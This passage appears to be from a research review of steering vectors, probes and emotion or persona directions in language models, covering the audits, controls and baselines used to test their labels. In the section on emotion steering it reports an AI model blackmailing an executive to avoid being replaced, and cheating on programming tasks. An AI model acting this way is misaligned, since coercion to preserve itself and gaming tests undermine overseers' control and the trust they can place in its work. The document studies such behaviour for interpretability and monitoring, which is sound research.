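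Steering vectors can point away from a feature. A direction from cold to warm should contain negative amounts of features that respond to coldness. A standard sparse autoencoder allows only positive amounts, so these features appear to be absent. Of the features active on either side of the corrigibility prompts, 51.2 per cent were more active on the side without corrigibility. A negative amount of one feature can also appear as a positive amount of another that points the opposite way. In one case, the autoencoder's breakdown of the vector included a feature that was rarely active on either set of prompts.

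These faults could explain a low recovery rate when researchers pass the vector itself through the autoencoder. They explain the near-perpendicular vectors less well, because the cosine similarity between two directions does not involve a bias term. The labels are also a weak point, because *AXBENCH* took its concepts from automated descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and Arad and colleagues found that the features that respond to a concept seldom steer towards it. Shukla's result is therefore good evidence that successful steering does not identify what a vector contains, but weaker evidence that the vectors lack the concept. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the activations on each side first and then subtracting the results, which keeps the inputs ordinary and allows negative amounts.

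### Effects that disappeared under a control

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) audited a steering direction that seemed to correct a model's logical errors. They asked Llama 3.2 1B whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model almost always answered that it followed, so it was nearly perfect when the first statement was "Alice is a friend of Bob" and the second was "Bob is a friend of Alice", but always wrong when the first was "Alice is married to Bob" and the second was "Alice is married to Alice".

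Researchers built a direction from the difference between activations on items the model got right and items it got wrong. Adding it at layer 13 of 16, only on items that contained a contradiction, raised accuracy on those items to 100 per cent. Accuracy on the other items stayed the same, as expected, because the model was not steered on them. Someone might well have labelled the direction "recognises contradictions".

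As a control, Yuan and Vlachos applied the direction to the kinds of inference that the model already handled well. Accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent because the model called valid inferences contradictions. The apparent improvement had come from pushing the model towards one answer. On three other reasoning benchmarks, steering along the direction had the same effect as directly raising the probability of that answer. Yuan and Vlachos point out that the model's successes and failures had coincided almost perfectly with which answer it gave, so the difference of means was bound to pick up the answer. The clearest result comes from this one small model. They also tested a Qwen model, but its accuracy before steering was only 45.2 per cent, too low for the control to work as intended.

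The same fault could affect a test of "warm versus cold" that asks the steered model to label customers' messages as warm or cold. If the direction just favours the word "warm", the model will also label furious complaints as warm.

A model's existing preferences can also make a mistaken label look correct. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that many directions labelled "correct" or "safe" track how probable the model already finds an answer, counting all the ways of expressing it. Models usually prefer correct answers, so a direction that favours probable answers will usually favour correct ones too. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues took a vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma 3 4B and tested it on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model had already preferred, even when it was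 wrong.

Suppose a steering vector raises the probability of whichever answer the model already prefers from 60 to 70 per cent. If the model starts out preferring the correct answer on four questions in five, the average probability of a correct answer rises from 56 to 62 per cent, and the vector seems to promote correctness. Splitting the questions by the model's original preference shows that the probability of a correct answer falls from 40 to 30 per cent on the remaining fifth. The steering result comes from one model and two sets of multiple-choice questions, so it may not extend to open conversation. But splitting the questions this way is easy, and researchers can do it in any steering test with fixed answers.

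In the second August 2026 audit, Wu, Zhao and Chen examined how a careless comparison between models could make larger ones seem easier to steer. They steered Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris, using the same raw strength and relative layer in each model, and measured the probability of the first target word. The effect grew steadily from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion-parameter model.

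But the same raw strength ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. The trend disappeared when they corrected any one of three choices: the unit of strength, the measure of the effect, or the fixed combination of layer and strength. When they corrected the units and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the effect changed by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95 per cent interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate increase is still possible.

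In each Qwen3 model up to 14 billion parameters, steering passed the audit's checks with target, control and random directions for between 71 and 100 per cent of 24 concepts. At one hand-picked layer and strength, the share had varied erratically between 25 and 88 per cent. The best layer was about four-fifths of the way through each model, whereas the hand-picked layer was two-thirds of the way through. A label that fails at one hand-picked layer may therefore pass at another.

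### Why the best direction for reading may not be the best for steering

Steering can also have less effect than expected because the direction is better suited to detecting a feature than to producing it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Warmth adds 1 to the first, and the topic adds an equal amount to both, which varies from topic to topic. A warm reply on a topic that adds 5 has the activation (6, 5), and a cold reply on a topic that adds 7 has (7, 7).

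With topics balanced, the difference of means is (1, 0). It scores these replies 6 and 7, so the cold one scores higher. The direction (1, −1) scores them 1 and 0 because subtracting the second number cancels the topic. This makes it better for reading warmth, even though warmth never affects the second number. Steering along (1, 0) changes only the number that warmth affects, while steering along (1, −1) also changes the second number, which depends only on the topic.

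*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests a whole range of directions between these two kinds, using the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (difference of means)

Here Σ is a table showing how the numbers in an activation vary together within each group, I is a table with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and ∝ means that the length of w doesn't matter. A small λ corrects strongly for variation within the groups, such as differences in topic. A very large λ gives the plain difference of means.

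A direction could look better at steering because it disturbs the model more, so the study compares all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. It tested truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was the difference of means or closer to it than the best direction for reading was. The exact best direction for steering was less consistent. For sentiment, one intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for reading and steering matched.

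A probe that steers badly may therefore still have the right label for monitoring.

### What a model reports and what it does

Choosing which output to measure matters as much as choosing the direction. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured both risk-taking behaviour and self-reports. They measured behaviour with two games in which a player turns cards or pumps a balloon to increase a reward but risks losing it. They measured self-reports with a general personality questionnaire and one about risky activities.

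They built directions from four kinds of material: instructions to take risks in one of the games, the model's own choices in a game, descriptions of risk-loving people, and broad personality profiles that never mention risk. For each direction, they took the difference between the results of adding and subtracting it, then divided this by the standard deviation of the same difference for random directions. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 of these units from the random average, on the intended side. These are the median effects.

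| Source of the direction | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-loving people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The directions from descriptions and profiles met the criterion in 31 of 40 tests of self-report and in none of 40 tests of behaviour. Increasing the steering strength did not change this. Someone who checked such a direction with a questionnaire would have confirmed the label "risk-seeking", although the direction had no reliable effect on how the model played.

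Only the directions from game instructions affected both kinds of output, and their effect on behaviour came largely from the instructions' wording. One instruction told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so its direction could have represented large quantities. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for superficial cues such as quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed any overlap with them from the steering directions. The instruction directions then kept only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour, while the directions from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent.

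The label "risk-seeking" needs qualification even for a steering direction built from behaviour in a game. When the researchers built a direction from the card game and tested it on the balloon game, or the reverse, it kept only 7 per cent of its effect, so "turns more cards" would be a safer name for the card-game direction.

The directions for behaviour and self-report were largely separate. Removing what the behaviour directions shared with the self-report directions left 92 to 97 per cent of the behaviour directions' effect. When Kocielnik and colleagues added one direction of each kind together, behaviour and self-report moved the same way in 91 per cent of cases. When they reversed the sign of the self-report direction, the two moved in opposite ways in 77 per cent of cases. Adding directions therefore worked roughly as expected here, unlike in Hewitt's example. The study covers a single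 trait and one-off decisions, so what models report and what they do may be more closely linked for other features. For "warm versus cold", raters should still judge the steered replies, because a model's claim to be warmer is evidence only about its self-report.

### What success and failure mean for the label

A steering test can fail even when a direction clearly tracks its named feature. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the difference between gains or losses that are realised, or settled, and those that are still only on paper. People tend to take different risks in the two cases. Walsh and Barkett built a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, and it separated the two cases in new texts. They then steered the model along this direction on 648 prompts that asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

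Pushing towards "realised" at a strength of 50 raised the average wager by 7.24 francs, and pushing the same distance towards "paper" raised it by 11.80 francs. The median change was zero both times. If the direction controlled the wager, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. Steering also spoiled some answers. With the push towards "paper", 222 of the 648 replies did not contain exactly the two whole numbers the prompt asked for. The well-formed answers alone showed the same pattern.

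This failure is evidence against the claim that the direction controls risky choices, at least at that layer and those strengths. It doesn't undermine the label "realised versus paper" as a description of the score, and it is only weak evidence that the distinction doesn't affect the model's bets. Walsh and Barkett also had the steered model classify each situation as realised or paper. A push of 100 raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent, and the opposite push lowered it to 12.0 per cent. That check used a slightly different version of the direction, and some prompts repeated the instructions. But if steering hardly changes the model's answer to a direct question about the feature, it can't show much about decisions that might depend on the feature. A failed test is more informative when another direction, applied at the same layer and strength, produces its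 intended effect.

A successful test supports the claim that, within a certain range of strengths, adding this direction makes this model's replies warmer, and that it changes warmth more than it changes other features and more than the control directions do. This claim is narrower than the label usually suggests. It may be enough for an engineer who wants to change the replies, but monitoring them also requires evidence from unsteered dialogues, because activation along a direction that produces warmth may not vary with warmth.

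The claim that the model itself uses the direction calls for a different intervention. Instead of adding warmth, the researcher removes the direction from the activations on ordinary prompts:

h' = h − (h · u)u

If the model uses u to produce warmth, removing u should make normally warm replies less warm, while removing random directions should have little effect. This result can still be hard to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues removed their twelve directions for superficial cues from the model's activations while it answered questionnaires. Steering almost stopped working, whereas removing twelve random directions left it intact. But removing the cue directions also changed the model's answers without steering, so it may have disrupted the model's ability to fill in a questionnaire at all. A test of warmth should therefore also check whether removing u makes replies garbled or off-topic.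 If it does, the loss of warmth is not evidence that the model used u to represent warmth.

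## How closely do emotion directions follow human ratings?

Researchers can test emotion labels against existing human ratings, whereas for most other features of conversation they have to collect their own. Psychologists have long asked people to rate words for valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and for arousal, which runs from calm to excited. "Terrified" and "gloomy" are both unpleasant, for example, but "terrified" is higher in arousal. The NRC-VAD lexicon contains such ratings for 44,728 English words.

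Researchers can check the order of words along a direction against human ratings. Having separate ratings for valence and arousal also makes discriminant evidence easier to get, because a direction labelled "valence" should follow the valence ratings but not the arousal ratings.

### Directions for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances. They computed the directions in three steps.

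1. They averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions.
3. They found the principal components that explained half of the variance in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, and removed them from every direction.

Because the comparison is with emotional stories in general, a low score on "calm" doesn't mean "agitated".

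To check the labels on other texts, Sofroniew and colleagues scored a large collection of documents and chat logs. The highest-scoring passages illustrated the right emotions, although top examples are weak evidence about the rest of the range. They also wrote 12 user messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog dying that morning, and scored each at the last token before the model's reply. Each message generally scored high on its intended emotion, but all twelve also scored high on "loving". A high "loving" score at that token probably reflects the sympathetic reply to come more than the user's emotion.

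In a more demanding check, a user said they had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain, and the dose varied from safe to dangerous. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, reports that the "afraid" score rose with the dose and the "calm" score fell. Vocabulary can't easily explain this, because only the number in the message changed.

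In another version, the user says they feel "really great" after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. Early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the "terrified" score was higher for the larger dose. The user expresses no fear in either message, so this score reflects how alarming the situation is rather than how the user says they feel.

Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of the 171 emotion directions. They compared the positions of 45 emotions on the first two components with people's ratings of those emotions from an earlier study. The first component explained 26 per cent of the variance and correlated with valence at 0.81. The second explained 15 per cent and correlated with arousal at 0.66. With only 45 words, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at about 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and 0.45 to 0.80 for arousal.

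These correlations support the names "valence" and "arousal" for two components of a set of directions, but they don't show that texts fall in the right order along either component. Sofroniew and colleagues call the result a sanity check and say a simple model of word meaning would be expected to find a similar structure in the stories.

### What steering changed

Steering tests with short answers partly supported the directions' names. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model complete "He feels" while they added each of 12 directions at half the typical length of an activation. Each direction made its own emotion word more probable and the other words less probable. The directions were less specific when the sentence began "I feel". The "desperate" direction, for example, also raised the probability of "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous".

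They then had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as explaining science in simple terms or defrauding elderly people. The model tended to choose activities more often if they had a higher "blissful" score (r = 0.71) and less often if they had a higher "hostile" score (r = −0.74). Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity raised that activity's Elo rating, a measure of how often it wins such comparisons, by an average of 212 points. Adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by an average of 303.

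At the same steering strength, the model sometimes described the wrong activity. For example, when steered with the "blissful" direction and asked to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about brightening someone's day. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from the model misreading the options.

Two further experiments used much weaker steering. In one, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction at 5 per cent of the typical activation length raised this to 72 per cent, and adding the "calm" direction at the same strength lowered it to zero.

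Neither valence nor arousal alone explains which directions had an effect. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, although they have opposite valence. Subtracting "calm" and subtracting "nervous" both increased it, although "calm" is low in arousal and "nervous" is high. The emotion labels therefore contain information that the two scales don't.

The choice of outcome matters here too, because blackmail doesn't always increase with anger. As the strength of "angry" increased, blackmail became more common and then less common. At the higher strengths, the model acted so angrily that it told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten with.

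In the other experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Across seven tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" direction at a strength of 0.1, and about 70 per cent of the time when they added it. In one example with the direction added, the model cheated but its writing showed no sign of desperation. They take this as evidence that a representation of an emotion can affect behaviour without showing in the text. But "desperate" may also be too broad a name for a direction that makes the model more willing to take shortcuts. Blind raters couldn't tell which explanation is right from the transcript, because it contains no desperation for them to rate.

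### Ordering 44,728 words

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking of individual words. They used the single-label texts from GoEmotions, a collection of texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they computed a direction by subtracting the average last-token activation on neutral texts from the average on texts with that emotion. They then asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and combined the principal components of the 27 directions into one axis that matched the valence ratings and another that matched the arousal ratings.

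In Llama 3.1 8B, positions on these axes correlated with the model's ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Those figures come from the same 27 emotions used to fit the axes, so they are weak evidence of how closely the axes would match ratings of other emotions.

Sun and colleagues ran a much better test by giving the model each of the 44,728 words in the NRC-VAD lexicon on its own and measuring the word's score on the valence and arousal axes. The correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the scores account for at most about half of the variance in the valence ratings and about 5 per cent in the arousal ratings.

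Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to missing context. They argue that how pleasant a word is forms a fairly stable part of its meaning, whereas how exciting it is depends on the situation. For example, "run" could describe a morning jog or an escape from a fire.

This is plausible, but the human raters also saw the words without a situation. If their arousal ratings are reliable, the words must carry information about arousal that the axis doesn't capture. Models can use that information too, at least for emotion words. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to rate their list, its arousal ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for the 45 words that both had rated.

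The arousal axis may be part of the problem. When Sun and colleagues fitted the axes to human ratings instead of the model's own ratings, the match for arousal across the 27 emotions rose from 0.87 to 0.95 in Llama, while the match for valence stayed at 0.97. The cosine similarity between the old and new axes was above 0.90 at every layer for valence, but the guaranteed minimum for arousal was only 0.65. Repeating the word test with the refitted arousal axis would show how much of the gap comes from the axis and how much from the lack of context.

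When used for steering, by contrast, the valence axis seemed to fit its label less cleanly than the arousal axis did. Sun and colleagues steered along both axes while the models answered 130 neutral prompts, and two automatic tools, rather than people, scored the replies. On a scale from 1 to 5, steering towards positive valence raised the replies' valence by 0.75, and steering the other way lowered it by 0.73. But both also raised arousal. Steering towards positive valence raised it by 0.49, almost as much as steering along the arousal axis did (0.50), and steering towards negative valence raised it by 0.22. Sun and colleagues point out that people tend to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant language as more arousing, so the overlap may be a property of emotional language rather than a fault in the axis.

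Steering along the arousal axis hardly changed valence, which is good evidence that the axis is distinct from valence, as its label implies. However, steering towards calm lowered arousal by only 0.16, a much weaker effect than steering in the opposite direction.

### Replications in open models

Two studies repeated Anthropic's method on models that anyone can download. One, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), used Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers computed directions in both models from both sets of stories. This let them separate the effects of the model reading the stories from those of the model that wrote them.

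Which model wrote the stories made little difference for valence but a large difference for arousal. The first component's correlation with human valence ratings peaked between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations of story writer and tested model. The second component's correlation with arousal ratings peaked at 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with Gemma's stories, but at only 0.17 and 0.21 with Apertus's stories. Gemma's stories gave higher arousal correlations in both models, so the advantage didn't come from a model reading its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest the reason is that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they have not tested this.

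A low correlation for the second component doesn't prove that arousal is absent. In Claude, arousal was spread over the second and third components in proportions that depended on the layer. Sun and colleagues found that no single component in Llama correlated with arousal above 0.54, but a combination of components reached 0.87. Apertus's stories may have moved arousal to other components without removing it.

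The correlation with valence also depended on the layer. In Apertus, it was near zero in the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it peaked early, and with Apertus's stories it fell to almost nothing by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. A researcher who copied Anthropic's choice of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model would probably have concluded that Gemma's first component had little to do with valence. The peak values are also biased upward because each is the highest from 31 or 40 layers.

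*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) covers Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Hollowell fixed the layer in advance at two-thirds of the way through each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories to the original design, because Anthropic had not released its stories. Across the six models, the correlation with human ratings ranged only from 0.71 to 0.78 for valence, but from 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. All six models were given the same stories, so the stories can't explain why the arousal correlation varied.

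### How much the words alone explain

Hollowell's most useful addition is a baseline that doesn't use the model's layers. Before the first layer, a model looks up each token in its embedding table, which stores one fixed list of numbers for each token, so the word "bank" gets the same list in a story about a river as in one about a loan. Hollowell applied the three steps of Anthropic's method to these lists instead of to activations.

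Averaging the lists ignores word order. "She was happy, not sad" and "She was sad, not happy" contain the same tokens, so they have the same average and the same score on any direction. Any difference between their scores in a later layer must come from how the model combines the words.

The studies' correlations with human ratings can now be compared with this baseline.

| Study | What the researchers ordered | Valence | Arousal |
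|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 45 emotion directions in Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Sun and colleagues | 44,728 single words in Llama | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Emotion directions in two models, stories by Gemma | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.41 to 0.45 |
| The same study | Emotion directions in two models, stories by Apertus | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Hollowell | 45 emotion directions in six models | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
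| The same study | 45 directions from the embedding tables alone | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.12 to 0.18 |

The embedding tables alone gave a correlation of about 0.5 with human valence ratings, even though the instructions for the stories ruled out the emotion words. Happy stories presumably contain more words like "smile", and frightened ones more words like "trembling", and such words are enough to roughly order the emotions by valence. A valence correlation of 0.75 should therefore be compared with 0.5, not with zero. The words alone account for about a quarter of the variance in human valence ratings, and the directions from the models' layers account for 51 to 60 per cent.

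The improvement of 0.2 to 0.3 is uncertain. Hollowell estimates the standard error of a difference between two such correlations at about 0.14, so the improvement in a single model is roughly two standard errors or less. This estimate is too high because it treats the two correlations as independent, although both use the same 45 emotions. The improvement appears in all six models, but the six results aren't independent because they use the same stories and ratings.

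For arousal, the embedding tables' correlations were not statistically significant in any model. The arousal information in the directions therefore seems to depend more on how the model processes the text. This fits Sun and colleagues' view that arousal depends on context, and may help explain why the arousal results varied so much between models and between sets of stories.

The baseline also weakens an argument based on agreement between models. Hollowell fitted a linear map from one model's emotion directions to another's and used it to predict the directions of emotions left out of the fitting. In every pair of models, the median prediction was closer to the correct emotion's direction than to any of the other 170. But maps between the embedding tables identified the correct emotion every time. Two models' emotion directions can therefore match closely just because similar words appear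 in the same stories.

Training shaped the embedding table by having the model predict text, so its numbers reflect more than each word's meaning in isolation. But the table has no information about how words fit together in a particular passage, so the Tylenol example is stronger evidence of processing than the correlation with valence. The danger in that example depends on the number and the drug together, and the difference appeared only in later layers.

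### From words to conversations

None of the correlations in the table was measured on conversations. But Anthropic proposes monitoring emotion directions during training or use, and treating a spike in "desperate" or "panic" as an early warning of bad behaviour. That requires accurate scores for whole dialogues, or at least for individual turns.

Of the four studies, only Anthropic's ranked whole conversations. For each direction, Sofroniew and colleagues ranked transcripts from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios by the average score over the model's own turns, then read the top fifty. They describe cases chosen to show the directions "active in interesting or non-obvious ways", and report no human ratings of the transcripts. In one case, the "surprised" score jumped when a user referred to a contract they had not attached. The label fits, but so does the researchers' own alternative,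 "something contradicts an assumption".

To test whose emotion a direction represents, the researchers had the model write dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited person and a melancholy assistant. For each emotion, they computed four directions, two for the person's emotion and two for the assistant's, with one of each pair measured on the person's turns and the other on the assistant's turns.

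The directions for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the person or the assistant was speaking. The two directions for the listener's emotion also resembled each other, but they were nearly perpendicular to the speaker directions. The pattern was the same when generic names replaced "Human" and "Assistant", so these directions distinguish the speaker from the listener rather than the user from the model. The original directions from stories were closer to the speaker directions.

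This is encouraging for someone monitoring a help desk, because on the agent's words, the customer's anger and the agent's kindness should lie along largely separate directions. The separation isn't complete, though, as the direction for "the other speaker is angry" had a cosine similarity of 0.36 with "the current speaker is sorry" and 0.34 with "the current speaker is guilty". An angry customer might raise the agent's "sorry" score even if the agent never apologises. Some of this overlap could come from the dialogues, because the model may write an apologetic reply to an angry person more convincingly than a cheerful reply.

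A second difficulty is that the directions follow the emotion relevant to the current phrase, not a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a direction for a speaker's underlying emotion by training a probe on dialogues in which characters showed, hid or had no occasion to express what they felt. On held-out dialogues of the same kinds, the probe chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent by chance. But it failed on a large collection of ordinary documents, where the passages it scored highest contained little recognisable emotion.

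Researchers tried to find directions for hidden emotions by using dialogues in which a speaker felt one emotion but displayed another. The resulting "anger" direction scored high when people said things like "I am not angry". Steering a frightened character along the "fear" direction made him insist that he wasn't afraid of anything, though an engineer relying on that label would have expected him to sound more afraid. The researchers concluded that these directions represent denying or deflecting an emotion, and renamed them accordingly.

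A fair test on conversations would therefore ask people to rate each turn, with separate questions about the speaker's emotion and the listener's. A single rating for a whole dialogue might reflect a lasting mood that the average score doesn't measure. Researchers could check whether the scores follow the ratings from turn to turn within each dialogue, and whether they do so better than the embedding table. If they don't, the direction adds little to counting emotional words.

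## How well does the Assistant Axis measure departure from a model's default character?

Human ratings already exist for valence but not for how far a chatbot departs from its usual character, so researchers have to build a standard from instructions, roles and judges. This makes it harder to tell whether a direction measures character or something that tends to change with it.

### Persona vectors

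*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a procedure that turns the description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", into a direction. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the procedure for ten personality traits.

1. A language model reads the description and writes five pairs of opposite instructions, 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring guide.
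2. The model under study answers half of the questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to suppress it.
3. The researchers compute the difference of means between the two sets of replies.

Feng and colleagues tested the vectors on the other 20 questions. Steering along the "outgoing" vector raised a judge's average rating of how outgoing the replies were from 45 to 98 out of 100. Steering along the "self-interested" vector raised the average rating for self-interest only from 8 to 21, which the researchers attribute to the model's safety training. The "nervous" and "careless" vectors also overlapped, with a positive cosine similarity, perhaps because texts about anxious people often describe them as distracted.

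*Neural Transparency* (2025) offers some evidence from unsteered models. A language model wrote five system prompts (standing instructions to a chatbot) for each of five levels of a trait, and the persona vector's score rose roughly linearly with the level. Because this test compares different prompts, the score could rise even if it reflected only what each prompt asks for. A more relevant test for monitoring is whether, among replies to the same prompt, those that raters find ruder also score higher on the "rude" vector.

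An LLM judge can also make a vector look better than it is. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) checked its judge against people, but warns that the judge may still favour some ways of expressing a trait. If the model that wrote the instructions favours the same ones, the vector could be rated highly for matching a narrow idea of "humorous" that many people don't share.

### From 275 roles to one axis

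In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied how the characters a model can play differ from each other, and where its default character lies among them. They looked at whole characters instead of single traits, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help compile 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and hive, and five instructions for each role. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 replies per role. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. The models also wrote 1,200 default replies to the same questions, with either no instruction or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

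GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each reply played its role fully, somewhat or not at all. "Somewhat" meant that the model still called itself an AI but showed some attributes of the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all reply tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, leaving out either category if it had fewer than ten replies. This gave 377 to 463 averages per model, and the researchers computed their principal components.

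It took 4 components to account for 70 per cent of the variance between the averages in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In 18,777 replies to ordinary chat messages, these components accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations, so most of that variance lies outside this "persona space".

The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of means:

axis = mean(default replies) − mean(averages for full role-play)

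Default replies score high on this axis by construction, so their high scores are not evidence that it measures what its name suggests. The low end is harder to interpret. A persona vector is built from instructions for both ends, but the low end of the Assistant Axis is an average of roles such as pirate, lawyer, ghost and swarm, which have little in common except that they are not the default.

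The judge counted a reply as full role-play only if the model did not mention being an AI, but default replies could mention it. Part of the axis may therefore reflect phrases like "as an AI" rather than character.

The direction is at least stable. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen from a random sample of 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Its cosine similarity with the original was 0.964, about the same as between two runs of their smaller version (0.969). The axis doesn't seem to depend on which roles are drawn from this list, though a list with fewer fantastical roles, such as ghosts, and more ordinary ones, such as shopkeepers, might give a different axis.

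### Naming the components

Lu and colleagues named the principal components by hand after looking at which roles lay at each end. The names below, including the question marks, are theirs.

| Component | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Role-playing to Assistant-like | Role-playing to Assistant-like | Role-playing to Assistant-like |
| Second | Informal to systematic | Collective to individual | Collective to individual |
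| Third | Solitary to relational? | Empathetic to blunt? | Passionate to robotic? |

The researchers compared components between models by correlating the roles' positions on them. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models on the first component, but only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama on the third, and Gemma's third component was nearly unrelated to either. The names of the third components are guesses, and a few examples can easily suggest names like these. The researchers say that understanding these components properly would require steering experiments and measurements.

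The high correlation on the first component shows that the three models order the roles in much the same way, but not what the order means. In Qwen, the roles at one end include bohemian, wanderer and trickster, and those at the other include evaluator, examiner and reviewer. "Colourful to businesslike" would describe this order as well as "departure from the default character" does.

The default replies were a better test, because the researchers had computed the components without them. If the first component runs from role-playing to Assistant-like, the default replies should lie near one end of it. On a scale where the two most extreme roles on each component are at 0 and 1, the default replies were 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

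In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the default replies were not at an end of the first component, and the component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from others. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using the difference of means rather than the first component. The two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three main models, so up to half of the axis's squared length may lie outside the first component. The original abstract of *The Assistant Axis* called the axis the "leading component" of persona space, but the conference version's abstract does not.

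It is unclear whether these directions describe the model's character or the text it is reading. Lu and colleagues gave the trained Gemma model's replies to the base version of Gemma, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. For every role, the average activations in the two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.99, and the similarity between their first components was 0.93. They infer that the model learned these distinctions between characters before it became an assistant. The result also means that a model can produce a low score just by reading a ghost's lines. An embedding-table baseline like Hollowell's would show how much of the score comes from the words alone.

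### What moves the score during a conversation

Persona drift is a model's gradual move away from the character its developers intended. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a 2024 study by Li and others that found significant drift within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model talked to itself.

Lu and colleagues looked for drift in new conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. They wrote five user profiles for each subject, and a language model added 20 topics per profile. This gave 100 conversations on each subject, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated this with three language models playing the user, so that the habits of one simulated user could not explain the results. A person read every transcript to check that it sounded natural.

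For each turn, the researchers averaged the activations of all the replies and projected the average onto the axis. In all three models, scores stayed stable in coding conversations and fell in conversations about emotional problems and philosophy, whichever model played the user. In writing conversations, Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice, while Llama was more stable than in any other kind of conversation.

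These averages may not show how a typical conversation moved. Some conversations ended early, and the researchers included any turn that at least ten conversations reached, so the average could fall partly because high-scoring conversations ended first.

Lu and colleagues also examined which messages came before low scores. They encoded 15,000 user messages for each model with a small embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used these numbers to predict the score of the next reply. The user's message alone explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in scores, but only 10 per cent of the variance in the change from the previous reply. The researchers conclude that the score depends mostly on the latest message, not on the model's earlier position on the axis. If so, "drift" is a slightly misleading word, because it suggests a movement that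 builds up over time.

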